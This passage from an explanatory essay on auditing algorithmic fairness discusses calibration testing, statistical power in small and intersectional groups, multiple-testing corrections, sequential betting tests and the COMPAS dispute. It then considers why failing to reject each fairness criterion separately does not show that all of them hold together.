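Many scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so few people share exactly the same score, and the auditor has to group similar scores into bins. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin, while narrow bins contain few people each. Lee and colleagues proved that if the outcome rate can be any continuous function of the score, no test can reliably detect miscalibration, however large the sample. The outcome rate could alternate above and below the score too rapidly for the auditor to detect it from the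 data. In the worst case, a test that rejects calibrated scores at most 5 percent of the time will miss a calibration error of 0.1 on their measure at least 95 percent of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random 5 percent of the time.

An auditor can detect calibration errors if they change smoothly with the score, but this takes more data than testing an ordinary rate. For a yes-or-no outcome and errors that change at a limited rate, the smallest detectable calibration error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of cases, compared with n^(−1/2) for an ordinary rate. To halve it, an auditor needs about 5.7 times as many cases, compared with four times as many for an ordinary rate. The best number of bins grows in proportion to n^(2/5), which is about 6 for 100 cases and 39 for 10,000 if the constant is one.

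The auditor usually does not know how smooth the errors are. Lee and colleagues' test, T-Cal, therefore runs with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and divides the significance level among these runs. With 10,000 cases, it uses 24 bin counts, each at a level of about 0.2 percent.

T-Cal also corrects for noise. If ten people have a calibrated score of 0.5, it is unlikely that exactly five will be positives, so the average squared difference between scores and observed rates is above zero even for a perfect score. Lee and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess. In tests of image classifiers on 8,000 images, they rejected calibration for one adjusted version of a model, which had a measured error of 1.57 percent, but not for another, which had a higher error of 1.84 percent. The measured error alone was a poor guide to the result, although the two versions also needed different tests because one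 could produce only a few distinct scores.

T-Cal does not compare demographic groups, so an auditor testing calibration within groups would have to run it separately on each group's cases.

### What known base rates can reveal

The theorem doesn't apply when the groups have equal base rates, and a small audit may fail to show that the rates differ. With 100 people per group, the estimated base-rate gap has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07. The true gap is 0.10, so the auditor will reject equal base rates only about 30 percent of the time. In about 24 percent of audits, the auditor will reject neither equal base rates nor equality of either error rate, and so can't rule out the special case in which all the criteria can hold.

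The auditor may find better information about base rates outside the sample, because estimating them requires records of outcomes but not scores. Suppose the court's records for many thousands of people show that the base rates are 50 and 40 percent. The auditor can use the gap identity, in which the sum of the violations equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the sum of group A's two average errors. The highest score is 0.7 and the lowest is 0.2, so the score must understate the risk of positives by at least 0.3 and overstate the risk of negatives by at least 0.2. The violations therefore add up to at least 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The auditor can calculate this bound without using any outcomes from the sample.

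The 100 people from group A make this more precise. The sum of the two average errors is 0.76 in the population, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.043. If the estimate equals the population value, the 95 percent confidence interval for the total violation runs from about 0.068 to 0.084. The auditor can be confident that the score violates at least one criterion even if none of the separate tests rejects, but may not be able to tell which one.

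*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) derives a similar equation and calls the total an "unfairness budget". Violations in opposite directions can cancel in this equation too, so a total near zero would not show that every criterion holds.

A yes-or-no label allows an even simpler check. An equation that Matsui Smola and Smola prove for whole distributions of scores becomes, for a label,

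q_A − q_B = p_A(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B),

where q is the share of a group with the label and TPR is the true positive rate. In the example, 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have the label, and the equation reads 0.20 = 0.07 + 0.08 + 0.05.

The last term cannot exceed the base-rate gap, 0.10, because TPR_B − FPR_B is at most 1. The first two terms must therefore add up to at least 0.10. Their sum is a weighted average of the gaps in the two rates, so at least one of those gaps must be 10 percentage points or more. The auditor needs only the base rates and the share of each group with the label, and does not have to match any label to an outcome. But the base rates must refer to the same outcome and the same population as the score. Arrest rates for a whole city would not be suitable for a score that a court uses only for people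 it has already charged.

### Groups of unequal size

Now suppose the auditor draws 200 people at random from a population in which group B makes up one tenth. A typical sample will contain 180 people from group A and only 20 from group B, eight of them positives and twelve negatives. The standard errors rise to 0.126 for the gap in false positive rates and 0.167 for the gap in false negative rates. In about 65 percent of audits, the auditor will reject neither equal false positive rates nor equal false negative rates, compared with 35 percent for two groups of 100.

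Adding more people from group A would hardly help. Even if the auditor knew group A's rates exactly, having only 20 people from group B would leave a 62 percent chance of rejecting neither criterion. An auditor who can choose whom to examine should therefore sample the groups separately.

In very small groups, no disparity may be large enough to detect. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calculates these limits for statistical parity. If 90 percent of the population receives an unfavourable prediction, the test can find that a group is at a disadvantage only if the group has at least 35 members, even when every member receives an unfavourable prediction. This is roughly what we would expect, because if each of 35 people independently had a 90 percent chance of an unfavourable prediction, all of them would receive one about 2.5 percent of the time.

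The normal approximation also becomes unreliable in small groups, so the paper switches to a Bayesian method when any count behind a comparison is below 30. That method updates a prior distribution for the unknown rates with the data and rejects equality if the resulting 95 percent interval excludes zero. A similar rule for false negative rates would require the Bayesian method even in the audit of 100 people per group, because group A has only about eight false negatives.

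Power also depends on the choice of test. *FairTree* (2026) reports simulations with 500 people in which a fluctuation test kept high power to detect a difference in prediction errors when the minority made up only 20 percent of the sample. A permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences found after randomly shuffling the group labels, had low power whatever the minority's share.

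### Corrections for multiple tests

An auditor who tests many criteria or many groups will sometimes reject a true hypothesis by chance. If all the hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false rejection at the 5 percent level is 14 percent with three independent tests (1 − 0.95³) and 64 percent with twenty. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

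Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. If the auditor tests both error rates and the positive predictive value, each at a third of the 5 percent level, an estimated difference must be 2.39 standard errors from zero to be significant, up from 1.96. With 100 people per group, the chance that the audit finds no significant difference in either error rate rises from 35 to 55 percent. If the auditor corrects for twenty tests, it rises to 81 percent.

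The impossibility result justifies a milder correction. If the auditor already knows that the base rates differ and that the label produces some false positives, at most two of the three criteria can be true. At most two rejections can be mistakes, so dividing the significance level by two is enough to keep the chance of any false rejection at or below 5 percent. This correction lowers the 55 percent to 48 percent.

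A combined test of the two error rates has more power still. The auditor divides each gap by its standard error, squares the results and adds them. At the true gaps, the total is 3.52 + 2.47 = 5.99, almost exactly the value needed to reject at the 5 percent level. The auditor would fail to reject in about 42 percent of audits. But a rejection does not show which error rate differs.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* warns that an auditor could test several fairness measures and report only the one that makes a system look best. It recommends reporting every measure tested.

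### Testing as the data arrive

A court that uses a score for years keeps producing new cases, so an auditor who rejects no criterion this year can test again later with more data. But repeating an ordinary test is a form of multiple testing, which raises the chance of a false rejection. If both groups have the same false positive rate and the auditor tests the accumulated data five times at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 14 percent.

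*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that remains valid however often the auditor checks the results. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets that the system is unfair. To test false positive rates, for example, she could take pairs of people whose actual outcomes were negative, one from each group. Suppose she stakes 40 percent of her money on group A having the higher rate. If only the person from group A has the high-risk label, her money is multiplied by 1.4. If only the person from group B has it, her money is multiplied by 0.6. Otherwise it stays the same. She can change her stake before each pair, but only using earlier results.

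If the false positive rates are equal, these gains and losses cancel out on average, and no betting strategy can be expected to make money. Ville's inequality then implies that her money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The auditor can therefore check her total after every pair and reject equality when it reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false rejection over the entire audit. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces this approach to early work by Abraham Wald and by Herbert Robbins and his colleagues.

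In the two-score example, 28.8 percent of pairs have the label only on group A's negative, and 12.8 percent have it only on group B's. If the sceptic always staked 40 percent of her money, she would typically reach 20 units after about 95 pairs, which requires roughly 190 people from group A and 160 from group B. A test with a fixed sample needed 223 people per group for 80 percent power, so the amounts of data are similar. In practice the sceptic would take longer, because she would have to learn a good stake from the results. The method lets the auditor stop early if the evidence is strong and continue if it is weak, but it does not extract much more information from a small sample.

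Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. In some cases, repeating the permutation test without a correction produced false rejections more than half the time. Halving the significance level at each new test made the auditor slower to detect real violations. The betting test kept false rejections at the intended level and almost always detected violations sooner than other tests with the same false positive rate.

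If a gap persists, the betting test will eventually reject equality with probability one. For a gap of size Δ, the expected number of bets is at most proportional to log(1/(Δ²α))/Δ², where α is the significance level, so halving the gap slightly more than quadruples this bound. If one group's cases arrive slowly, the auditor has to wait for a new case from that group before betting again. Extra cases from the other group do little to shorten the wait.

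The guarantee does not cover temporary violations. If a model treats the groups differently for a few months and a later update removes the gap, the test may never reject, although it probably will if the gap was large and lasted long enough.

To test several criteria, the sceptic divides her money among several games. With two games, one has to reach 40 times its starting amount instead of 20. In the example, this raises the typical number of pairs needed for the false positive rate from about 95 to 117.

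If the violation guaranteed by the theorem persists and the auditor keeps testing every criterion for exact equality, the sceptic will eventually win one of her games. This may not happen if the auditor allows a tolerance. Chugg and colleagues adapt their test to this case, but the time it takes to detect a gap then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance, and the test is not guaranteed to detect a smaller gap. In the two-score example, the version in which the designer shifted each group's scores by 0.025 violated every criterion, but none by more than 3 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, an auditor could test that score indefinitely and probably never reject any criterion.

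## Has this happened with real data?

The public dispute that made the impossibility theorems famous was about COMPAS, the reoffending score described earlier. Both sides had the records of several thousand defendants, so the dispute did not come from a small sample. But those records include racial groups too small to test, and many of the data sets researchers use to try out fairness methods are smaller than the COMPAS data.

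### The COMPAS dispute

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Their news organisation, ProPublica, had obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters limited their analysis to people scored before trial and checked who was arrested again within two years.

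In COMPAS, scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats both medium and high scores as high risk. It gives counts for 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. The standard errors below are calculated from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
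| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (44.85%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.45%) | 21.4 | 1.6 |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (27.99%) | 461 of 966 (47.72%) | 19.7 | 1.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (62.97%) | 505 of 854 (59.13%) | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The gap in false positive rates is about 13 times its standard error, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 18.2 to 24.5 percentage points. The gap in false negative rates is about 10 times its standard error. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain either gap.

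Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, argues that the scores are not racially biased because they are equally accurate for Black and white defendants and satisfy predictive parity. The two sides relied on different rows of the table. Because the base rates differ (51 and 39 percent), Chouldechova's formula implies that all three rows can show equality between the groups only if the label produces no false positives.

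The third row supports the company less than its reply suggests. The test for equal predictive values narrowly fails to reject, with a P value of about 0.05, and the confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 7.7 points. Even with 3,028 people labelled high risk, an auditor could not rule out a gap of 7 points.

A large sample also doesn't correct errors in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's file contains too many reoffenders, because the two-year cut-off removed only people who had not reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and also lowers the predictive values. If the surplus reoffenders resembled the others and were equally common in both groups, the predictive values would fall to about 54 and 50 percent. The false positive rates would hardly change, since they depend only on people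 who did not reoffend.

### Was the score calibrated?

In their September 2016 rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed data on 5,278 Black and white defendants from a slightly smaller version of the file. They objected, among other things, that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. If only high scores count as high risk, the false positive rates fall to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between them rises from 1.9 to 2.9.

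Their main test used logistic regression to predict rearrest from a defendant's score, age and sex, and then added race. At the same score, age and sex, the odds of rearrest were 9 percent higher for Black defendants, but adding race barely improved the fit (P is about 0.19, based on their reported fit statistics). Letting the effect of the score differ by race improved it even less. They concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for Black and white defendants.

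This analysis matches people on age and sex as well as score, so it only approximates a test of calibration within groups, which matches on score alone. The counts in the rejoinder allow a more direct comparison.

| COMPAS category | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested | Gap in points | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 408 of 1,407 (29%) | 473 of 1,346 (35%) | 6.1 | below 0.001 |
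| Medium | 252 of 473 (53%) | 554 of 984 (56%) | 3.0 | 0.28 |
| High | 162 of 223 (73%) | 634 of 845 (75%) | 2.4 | 0.48 |

A combined test of the three rows rejects equal rearrest rates (P ≈ 0.004). Nearly all the evidence comes from the low category, which covers four scores. White defendants' scores were concentrated at the bottom of the scale, so the gap may come from the groups having different mixes of scores within that category. It does not prove that a score of 3, for example, corresponds to different rearrest rates in the two groups.

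In the smaller file, the positive predictive values are 65.0 and 59.5 percent, and the P value for the difference is about 0.01. An auditor using the 5 percent level would therefore reject predictive parity in this file but not in the larger one, even though the two files come from the same court and overlap heavily.

ProPublica had instead tested whether the gap in rearrest risk between high and low scores was the same for both races. High-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants. The P value for this difference was 0.057, and ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently for the two groups. Flores and colleagues called this "data torturing". They were right that 0.057 misses the usual 0.05 threshold, but that isn't evidence that the score performs equally well for both groups.

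The clearest failure of calibration in ProPublica's analysis is between women and men, though sex attracted much less attention than race. Among people rated high risk, an estimated 47.5 percent of women and 61.2 percent of men reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### What a smaller COMPAS audit would have found

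Flores and colleagues point out that trivial differences can be statistically significant in a large sample. They suggest drawing a smaller random sample or using a stricter significance level such as 0.001, but they prefer reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which is the best of the three options. Tests on the full data reject equal error rates at almost any significance level, so a stricter level would not have changed that result. A smaller sample might have changed it, but only by discarding evidence.

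The table shows how often an auditor would fail to reject each criterion with a random sample of 50, 100 or 200 defendants of each race from ProPublica's 7,214. The calculations use the normal approximation and treat the rates in the full file as the true ones.

| Defendants per group | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates | Both error-rate criteria | Both, and equal predictive values |
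|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 72% | 44% | 42% |
| 100 | 34% | 50% | 17% | 16% |
| 200 | 8% | 21% | 2% | 2% |

With 50 defendants per group, more than two in five audits would have found no significant gap on any of the three criteria. There would probably have been no story to publish, although the score and its error rates would have been the same. With 100 per group, the chance of finding no significant gap is about one in six, roughly half that in the invented two-score example, because the COMPAS gaps are larger.

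The last two columns are close together because a small audit provides almost no information about predictive values. With 100 defendants per group, the test would reject equality only about 7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if the predictive values were identical.

### Groups that the file barely covers

Even without subsampling, there can be too little data on the smaller racial groups. ProPublica fitted a regression to 6,172 defendants to see which racial groups were more likely to get medium or high scores after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Only 31 of the defendants were Asian and 11 were Native American.

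The odds of a higher score were 1.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white defendants, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 1.8. For Native American defendants the estimate was 4.0, the largest of any group, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 18, so an auditor would fail to reject equal treatment. For Asian defendants the estimate was 0.8, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.0, which is compatible with either much better or much worse treatment than white defendants received.

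Dividing people by several attributes at once makes the groups even smaller. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* splits the COMPAS dataset by six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which gives 36 groups. Two of them, Asian women under 25 and Native American women under 25, are empty.

### Adapting the test to the size of the group

That paper is the most detailed attempt to deal with such groups on real data. It mainly tests statistical parity between each group and everyone else. Many auditors call a system unfair if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, whether the group has 10 members or 10,000. The paper replaces the threshold with a test of whether the difference is zero.

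For large groups this is a Wald test, as in the calculations above. For small groups the paper uses the Bayesian test from earlier, with a flat prior over the shares of people in four cells (favourable or unfavourable prediction, inside or outside the group). The interval is the middle 95 percent of the differences computed from many random draws from the updated distribution.

Census data on income show why the small-group test is necessary. One test set contained only two girls under 18 in the "Other" racial category, and the model predicted a high income for neither. An observed rate of zero makes p(1 − p) zero, so the estimated standard error of the girls' rate is also zero, as if the rate were known exactly. The Wald interval runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, and an auditor who trusted it would declare a disparity based on two people. Resampling the data gives the same interval, because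 every resample of the two girls also has a rate of zero. The Bayesian interval runs from −19 to +49 points. For the 1,522 Black people in the data, the Wald and Bayesian intervals are almost identical.

Across all groups and 20 random splits of the census data, the procedure found 1,159 violations when it used the Wald test wherever every cell held at least one person, and 1,097 when it used the test only where every cell held at least 30. About 5 percent of the rejections therefore depended on using the normal approximation where it fails.

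The experiments use four data sets: COMPAS, the census data, 1,000 German loan applicants and 649 Portuguese school pupils. For each, the researchers trained their own classifier on two thirds of the records and audited it on the rest, repeating this 20 times. The COMPAS results therefore apply to the researchers' classifier, not to Northpointe's score. The researchers compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points.

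- In one small COMPAS group, the estimated gap exceeded the threshold in every division of the data, but the intervals were too wide for the test to reject parity.
- In another small group, the threshold signalled a violation in about half the divisions, while the test never rejected parity.
- In a larger COMPAS group the threshold also wavered, while the test rejected parity every time.
- In a large group in the census data, the gap stayed below the threshold, but the test rejected parity because the estimate was so precise.

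The paper presents the first kind of case as a false alarm and the last as a missed disparity. Ferrara (2026), the paper's lead author, goes further in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describing many of the violations that standard metrics flag in intersectional groups as "essentially noise". The experiments do not establish this, because nobody knows the true gaps in these groups, and a wide interval that includes zero also includes large disparities. A steady verdict is not always a merit either, since a test with little power can fail to reject every time.

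The missed disparity is also open to question. A gap below 10 points in a large group is real if the test rejects parity, but an auditor who chose 10 points as a tolerance has already decided to accept it. A test of exact equality cannot show whether that decision was right. The paper's strongest point is the narrower one that applying a single threshold to point estimates alone confuses the size of a gap with the evidence for it.

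The paper also examines an older remedy, which multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, so a 50-point gap in a group that makes up 1 percent of the population counts the same as a 1-point gap in a group that makes up half. In all four data sets, no cut-off on this weighted gap separated the groups where the test rejected parity from the groups where it did not.

The same tests work for equal true positive rates, and the paper reports the results for COMPAS and the census data. The intervals are wider because they use only people with the favourable outcome. But the paper tests one criterion at a time and does not examine how often a group passes several incompatible ones together.

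### When researchers know the true disparity

The true gap in real data is unknown, so some researchers create a known one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a 2026 study of methods for training fairer models, planted a 15-point gap in subgroups of different sizes. Its test detected the gap in about 9 percent of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95 percent when it had 120.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) simulated medical records for 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients for each. They audited a risk model across 15 attributes such as income, race and age, measuring unfairness as the larger of the between-group gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Although the data sets are large, the median group had only 308 patients in the test data, and far fewer with the disease.

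The effect is clearest for age. The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points but was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 patients with the disease, and by the researchers' calculation the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The gap between the sexes averaged 3 points and was also not significant for any disease. Someone who saw only the list of significant results could not tell that the age gap was larger than the sex gap.

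By the same calculation, 12 of the 15 attributes had too few cases to reliably detect a gap as large as the one observed. This probably understates the audit's power, since 7 of those 12 attributes had significant results for all 16 diseases. The calculation uses only the smallest group for each attribute, whereas the test can also detect differences between larger groups.

### Published audits

The closest published example of several incompatible criteria passing at once is the audit of credit-scoring models by Hurlin and colleagues, described at the start. But credit data sets can be too small for passing to be strong evidence that a model meets the criteria. In the German loan data, 109 of the 310 women and 191 of the 690 men were bad credit risks. An audit on a third of the data would include about 36 women and 64 men who were bad risks. If a model wrongly classed about half of them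 as good risks, a test would detect a 10-point gap between the sexes in that error rate only about 16 percent of the time, and would miss even a 20-point gap about half the time.

There seems to be no well-known audit in medicine or pretrial risk assessment that tested both error rates and calibration on small groups and found no significant difference in either. Both literatures are large, so an example may exist. The nearest case is a company's audit of its own product, which tested only one criterion.

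Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, examined software that checks whether a treatment meets a health insurer's conditions for payment. The software either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and set a tolerance of 5 percentage points in advance. The power figures below assume a gap of that size.

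| Attribute | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Age | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Income (judged by type of insurance) | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 | 0.88 |
| Race (white or non-white) | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 | 0.51 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant, but some are estimated much more precisely than others. For sex and age, the data rule out any gap larger than 2 points. For race, the interval barely fits within the tolerance, and it extends beyond 5 points after adjustment for the type of treatment and one other attribute, so Selvaraj and colleagues call the result for race inconclusive. The width of the interval implies that one of the two racial groups had only about 170 cases, with about a dozen errors. The software's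 records stated the patient's race in only 13 percent of cases, and those patients may not be typical of the rest.

The audit also combines two kinds of error with different consequences. A wrong approval gives a patient treatment that the insurer's rules do not cover, while an unnecessary referral to a human reviewer can delay covered treatment. If one group had 5 percent unnecessary referrals and 1 percent wrong approvals, and the other had the reverse, both would have an error rate of 6 percent. The audit would find no difference however many cases it included. It did not test calibration, because the software gives a recommendation without a probability.

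## If no criterion is rejected, may one believe that all of them hold?

Suppose an auditor examines 100 people from each group in the two-score example, and every sample rate happens to equal the population rate. The auditor tests three criteria for the high-risk label and also tests whether the base rates are equal.

| Hypothesis | Group A | Group B | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 18 of 50 | 12 of 60 | 0.06 |
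| Equal false negative rates | 8 of 50 | 12 of 40 | 0.12 |
| Equal positive predictive values | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 1.00 |
| Equal base rates | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.15 |

Only the predictive values are equal in the population, but at the 5 percent level the auditor rejects none of the criteria. Concluding that the label satisfies all of them would involve two mistakes. The first is treating a hypothesis as true because the auditor has not rejected it, and the second is moving from accepting each criterion separately to accepting all of them together.

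### Failing to reject both a hypothesis and its opposite

The estimated gap in false positive rates is 16 points, with a standard error of 8.5. A one-sided test of the hypothesis that the true gap is at most 10 points would reject it only if the estimate were above 24 points. A test of the opposite hypothesis, that the gap is more than 10 points, would reject it only if the estimate were below −4. The auditor rejects neither hypothesis, but can't consistently believe both.

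Izbicki and Esteves (2015), in *Logical consistency in simultaneous statistical test procedures*, give a similar example with a single measurement. They note that it does not trouble most advocates of classical tests, because those advocates read the result as "not reject" rather than "accept".

A failure to reject can still be some evidence for equality. The test fails to reject 95 percent of the time if the false positive rates are equal, and 53 percent of the time if they differ by 16 points. Someone who gave these two possibilities even odds, and learns only that the test did not reject, should give equality a probability of 64 percent. The same reasoning gives 59 percent for equal false negative rates when the alternative is a gap of 14 points. If the two questions are independent, the probability that both pairs of rates are equal is only 38 percent.

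The auditor, who has seen the estimates, should be even less confident. An estimated gap of 16 points is about six times as likely if the true gap is 16 points as if it is zero. An auditor who initially gave equal false positive rates a 50 percent chance should therefore lower that to about 15 percent, even though the test did not reject equality.

### The joint confidence region

To judge the criteria together, the auditor needs a joint confidence region, which contains every combination of values reasonably compatible with the whole sample. Each combination here consists of the gaps in base rates, false positive rates and false negative rates. As in the combined test of the two error rates, the auditor measures each gap's distance from its estimate in standard errors, squares the distances and adds them. The 95 percent region contains all combinations for which this sum is at most 7.81.

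If all three gaps are zero, the predictive values are equal too. Conversely, by Chouldechova's formula, a label that produces some true and some false positives can meet all three criteria only if the base rates are equal. All the criteria therefore hold only at the point where every gap is zero. The total for this point is 2.04 + 3.52 + 2.47 = 8.03, just outside the region, and the P value is about 0.045. The auditor can reject the claim that all three criteria hold, even though testing each one separately rejects none of them.

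The region includes some populations with equal false positive rates, some with equal false negative rates and some with equal predictive values, but none with all three.

The result depends on how much the auditor knows. In each audit below, the sample rates match the population rates and no single criterion is rejected.

| Audit | Does the region include equal base rates? | Does it include all three criteria together? |
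|---|---|---|
| 50 people per group | Yes | Yes |
| 100 people per group | Yes | No |
| 100 people per group, with base rates known from court records | No | No |

With 50 people per group, the total is only 4.0 when every gap is set to zero, so the data are compatible with all the criteria holding at once. The data are equally compatible with gaps of 32 points for false positives and 28 for false negatives, twice the real gaps, because these are as far from the estimates as zero gaps are.

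With 100 people per group, equal base rates remain possible, but not in combination with equal error rates.

If court records show that the base rates are 50 and 40 percent, the auditor can conclude without a joint test that at least one criterion fails, because the base rates differ and the label has produced both true and false positives.

At the known base rates, a label with equal false positive rates and equal predictive values would go to five people in group A for every six in group B. In the sample, the label went to 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. A departure this large from the five-to-six ratio would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 audits. Either the false positive rates or the predictive values must therefore differ, but the auditor still can't tell which.

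### Coherence and consonance

In multiple testing, a procedure is consonant if, whenever it rejects a conjunction of hypotheses, it also rejects at least one of them. This audit is not consonant. Izbicki and Esteves credit the idea to the statistician K. R. Gabriel, who introduced it in 1969. In their example, a test rejects the hypothesis that three groups of 20 have the same mean (P = 0.0498). But it doesn't reject equality between the first and second groups (P = 0.26) or between the first and third (P = 0.09), even though these two equalities together imply that all three means are the same.

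They call the result puzzling, and report that many statisticians want consonance because investigators need to know where a difference lies. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that a consonant procedure's rejections of individual hypotheses already contain everything it has found. *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (2019) associates consonance with the ability to pinpoint effects, but also cites an argument that procedures without it can be far more powerful when there are many hypotheses. It is useful for a fairness auditor to know that something is wrong even without knowing what, and here the tests of single criteria alone would not have shown a problem.

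A related requirement, coherence, is that a procedure that rejects a hypothesis must also reject any hypothesis that implies it. Izbicki and Esteves, who call this property monotonicity, describe a violation in a case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought against the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The plaintiff's expert had to explain to the judge why a one-sided test, with a P value of 0.037, was better than a two-sided test, with a P value of 0.074. At the 5 percent level, the one-sided test rejects the hypothesis that a difference is zero or less, but the two-sided test does not reject the hypothesis that it is exactly zero, even though the second hypothesis implies the first.

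A fairness audit can be incoherent in the same way. Suppose two groups each have 50 positives and 50 negatives, with 8 false negatives in each group, but 18 false positives in one and 9 in the other. A test of the false positive rates alone rejects equality (P ≈ 0.04). A joint test does not reject the claim that all three criteria hold (P ≈ 0.25), because it combines this difference with two comparisons that show none. An auditor who looked only at the joint test would conclude that the data are compatible with all three criteria, even though a separate test rejects one of them.

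The closure method prevents such contradictions by rejecting a hypothesis only if it also rejects every tested hypothesis that implies it. Here the auditor would have to withdraw the rejection of equal false positive rates. The auditor could instead base every test on one joint region and reject a hypothesis only if no point in the region satisfies it. This guarantees coherence but reduces power. In the audit of 100 people per group, the estimated gap in false positive rates would have to exceed 24 points, not 17, before the auditor could reject equality.

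An auditor can also use the joint region to decide when separate conclusions may be combined. *Logically-consistent hypothesis testing in the hexagon of oppositions* (2019) distinguishes "possible" hypotheses from "necessary" ones. A hypothesis is possible if the region overlaps it, and necessary if the whole region lies inside it. If two hypotheses are necessary, so is their conjunction, because the region lies inside both. But two hypotheses can each be possible even when their conjunction is not. Failing to reject a criterion shows only that it is possible, so an auditor who wants to conclude that all the criteria nearly hold needs tests that can establish near-equality.

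No useful yes-or-no test satisfies every logical requirement. Izbicki and Esteves consider tests that are coherent and consonant and always reject exactly one of a hypothesis and its negation. Under general conditions, using such a test amounts to reading the answer from the point estimate. *The Logical Consistency of Simultaneous Agnostic Hypothesis Tests* calls these tests trivial. An auditor who used one would declare a label unfair whenever the estimated rates differed at all. "Agnostic" tests allow a third verdict, neither accepting nor rejecting, which would be right for the false positive rates in the audit of 100 people per group.

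### The lottery and the preface

In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, statements that seem acceptable one by one cannot all be true. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. It seems reasonable to accept that ticket 1 will not win, since its probability of losing is 0.999999, and the same goes for every other ticket. But together these statements imply that no ticket will win, which is false. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, quotes Kyburg as saying that these statements are hard to distinguish from "thoroughly acceptable statistical hypotheses". Kyburg concluded that a person may accept two statements without being committed to their conjunction, and he called the habit of always conjoining accepted statements "conjunctivitis".

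*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book but has learnt from earlier books that some statements in the new one are probably wrong. The author therefore admits in the preface that the book contains errors. Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational although the set of beliefs is not.

An auditor who knows the base rates is in a position similar to those Kyburg and Makinson described, though neither was writing about fairness. A criterion's failure corresponds to a lottery ticket winning, because at least one criterion must fail, but here more than one can. Someone might therefore defend the auditor by arguing that it is reasonable to accept each criterion separately, as long as nobody asserts all three together.

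This defence fails because the criteria's probabilities are too low. If three criteria cannot all hold, their probabilities of failure must add up to at least 100 percent, so at least one criterion has a probability of failure of one third or more. In the lottery, by contrast, the risk is divided among a million tickets. Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* discusses the "Lockean thesis", which says that it is rational to believe a statement if and only if one's degree of belief in it is above some high threshold. Three criteria that cannot all hold cannot each have a probability of 95 percent, because that would require at least 20 criteria.

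Wheeler (2002), in *Statistical Defaults and Paraconsistency*, argues that classical statistical inference tolerates inconsistent conclusions. On this account, a person accepts a conclusion with a warning that it has a small, preassigned chance of being false. The auditor can attach such a warning to a rejection, because the tests wrongly reject a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time, but not to a failure to reject. The test of equal false positive rates, for example, misses the true gap more than half the time.

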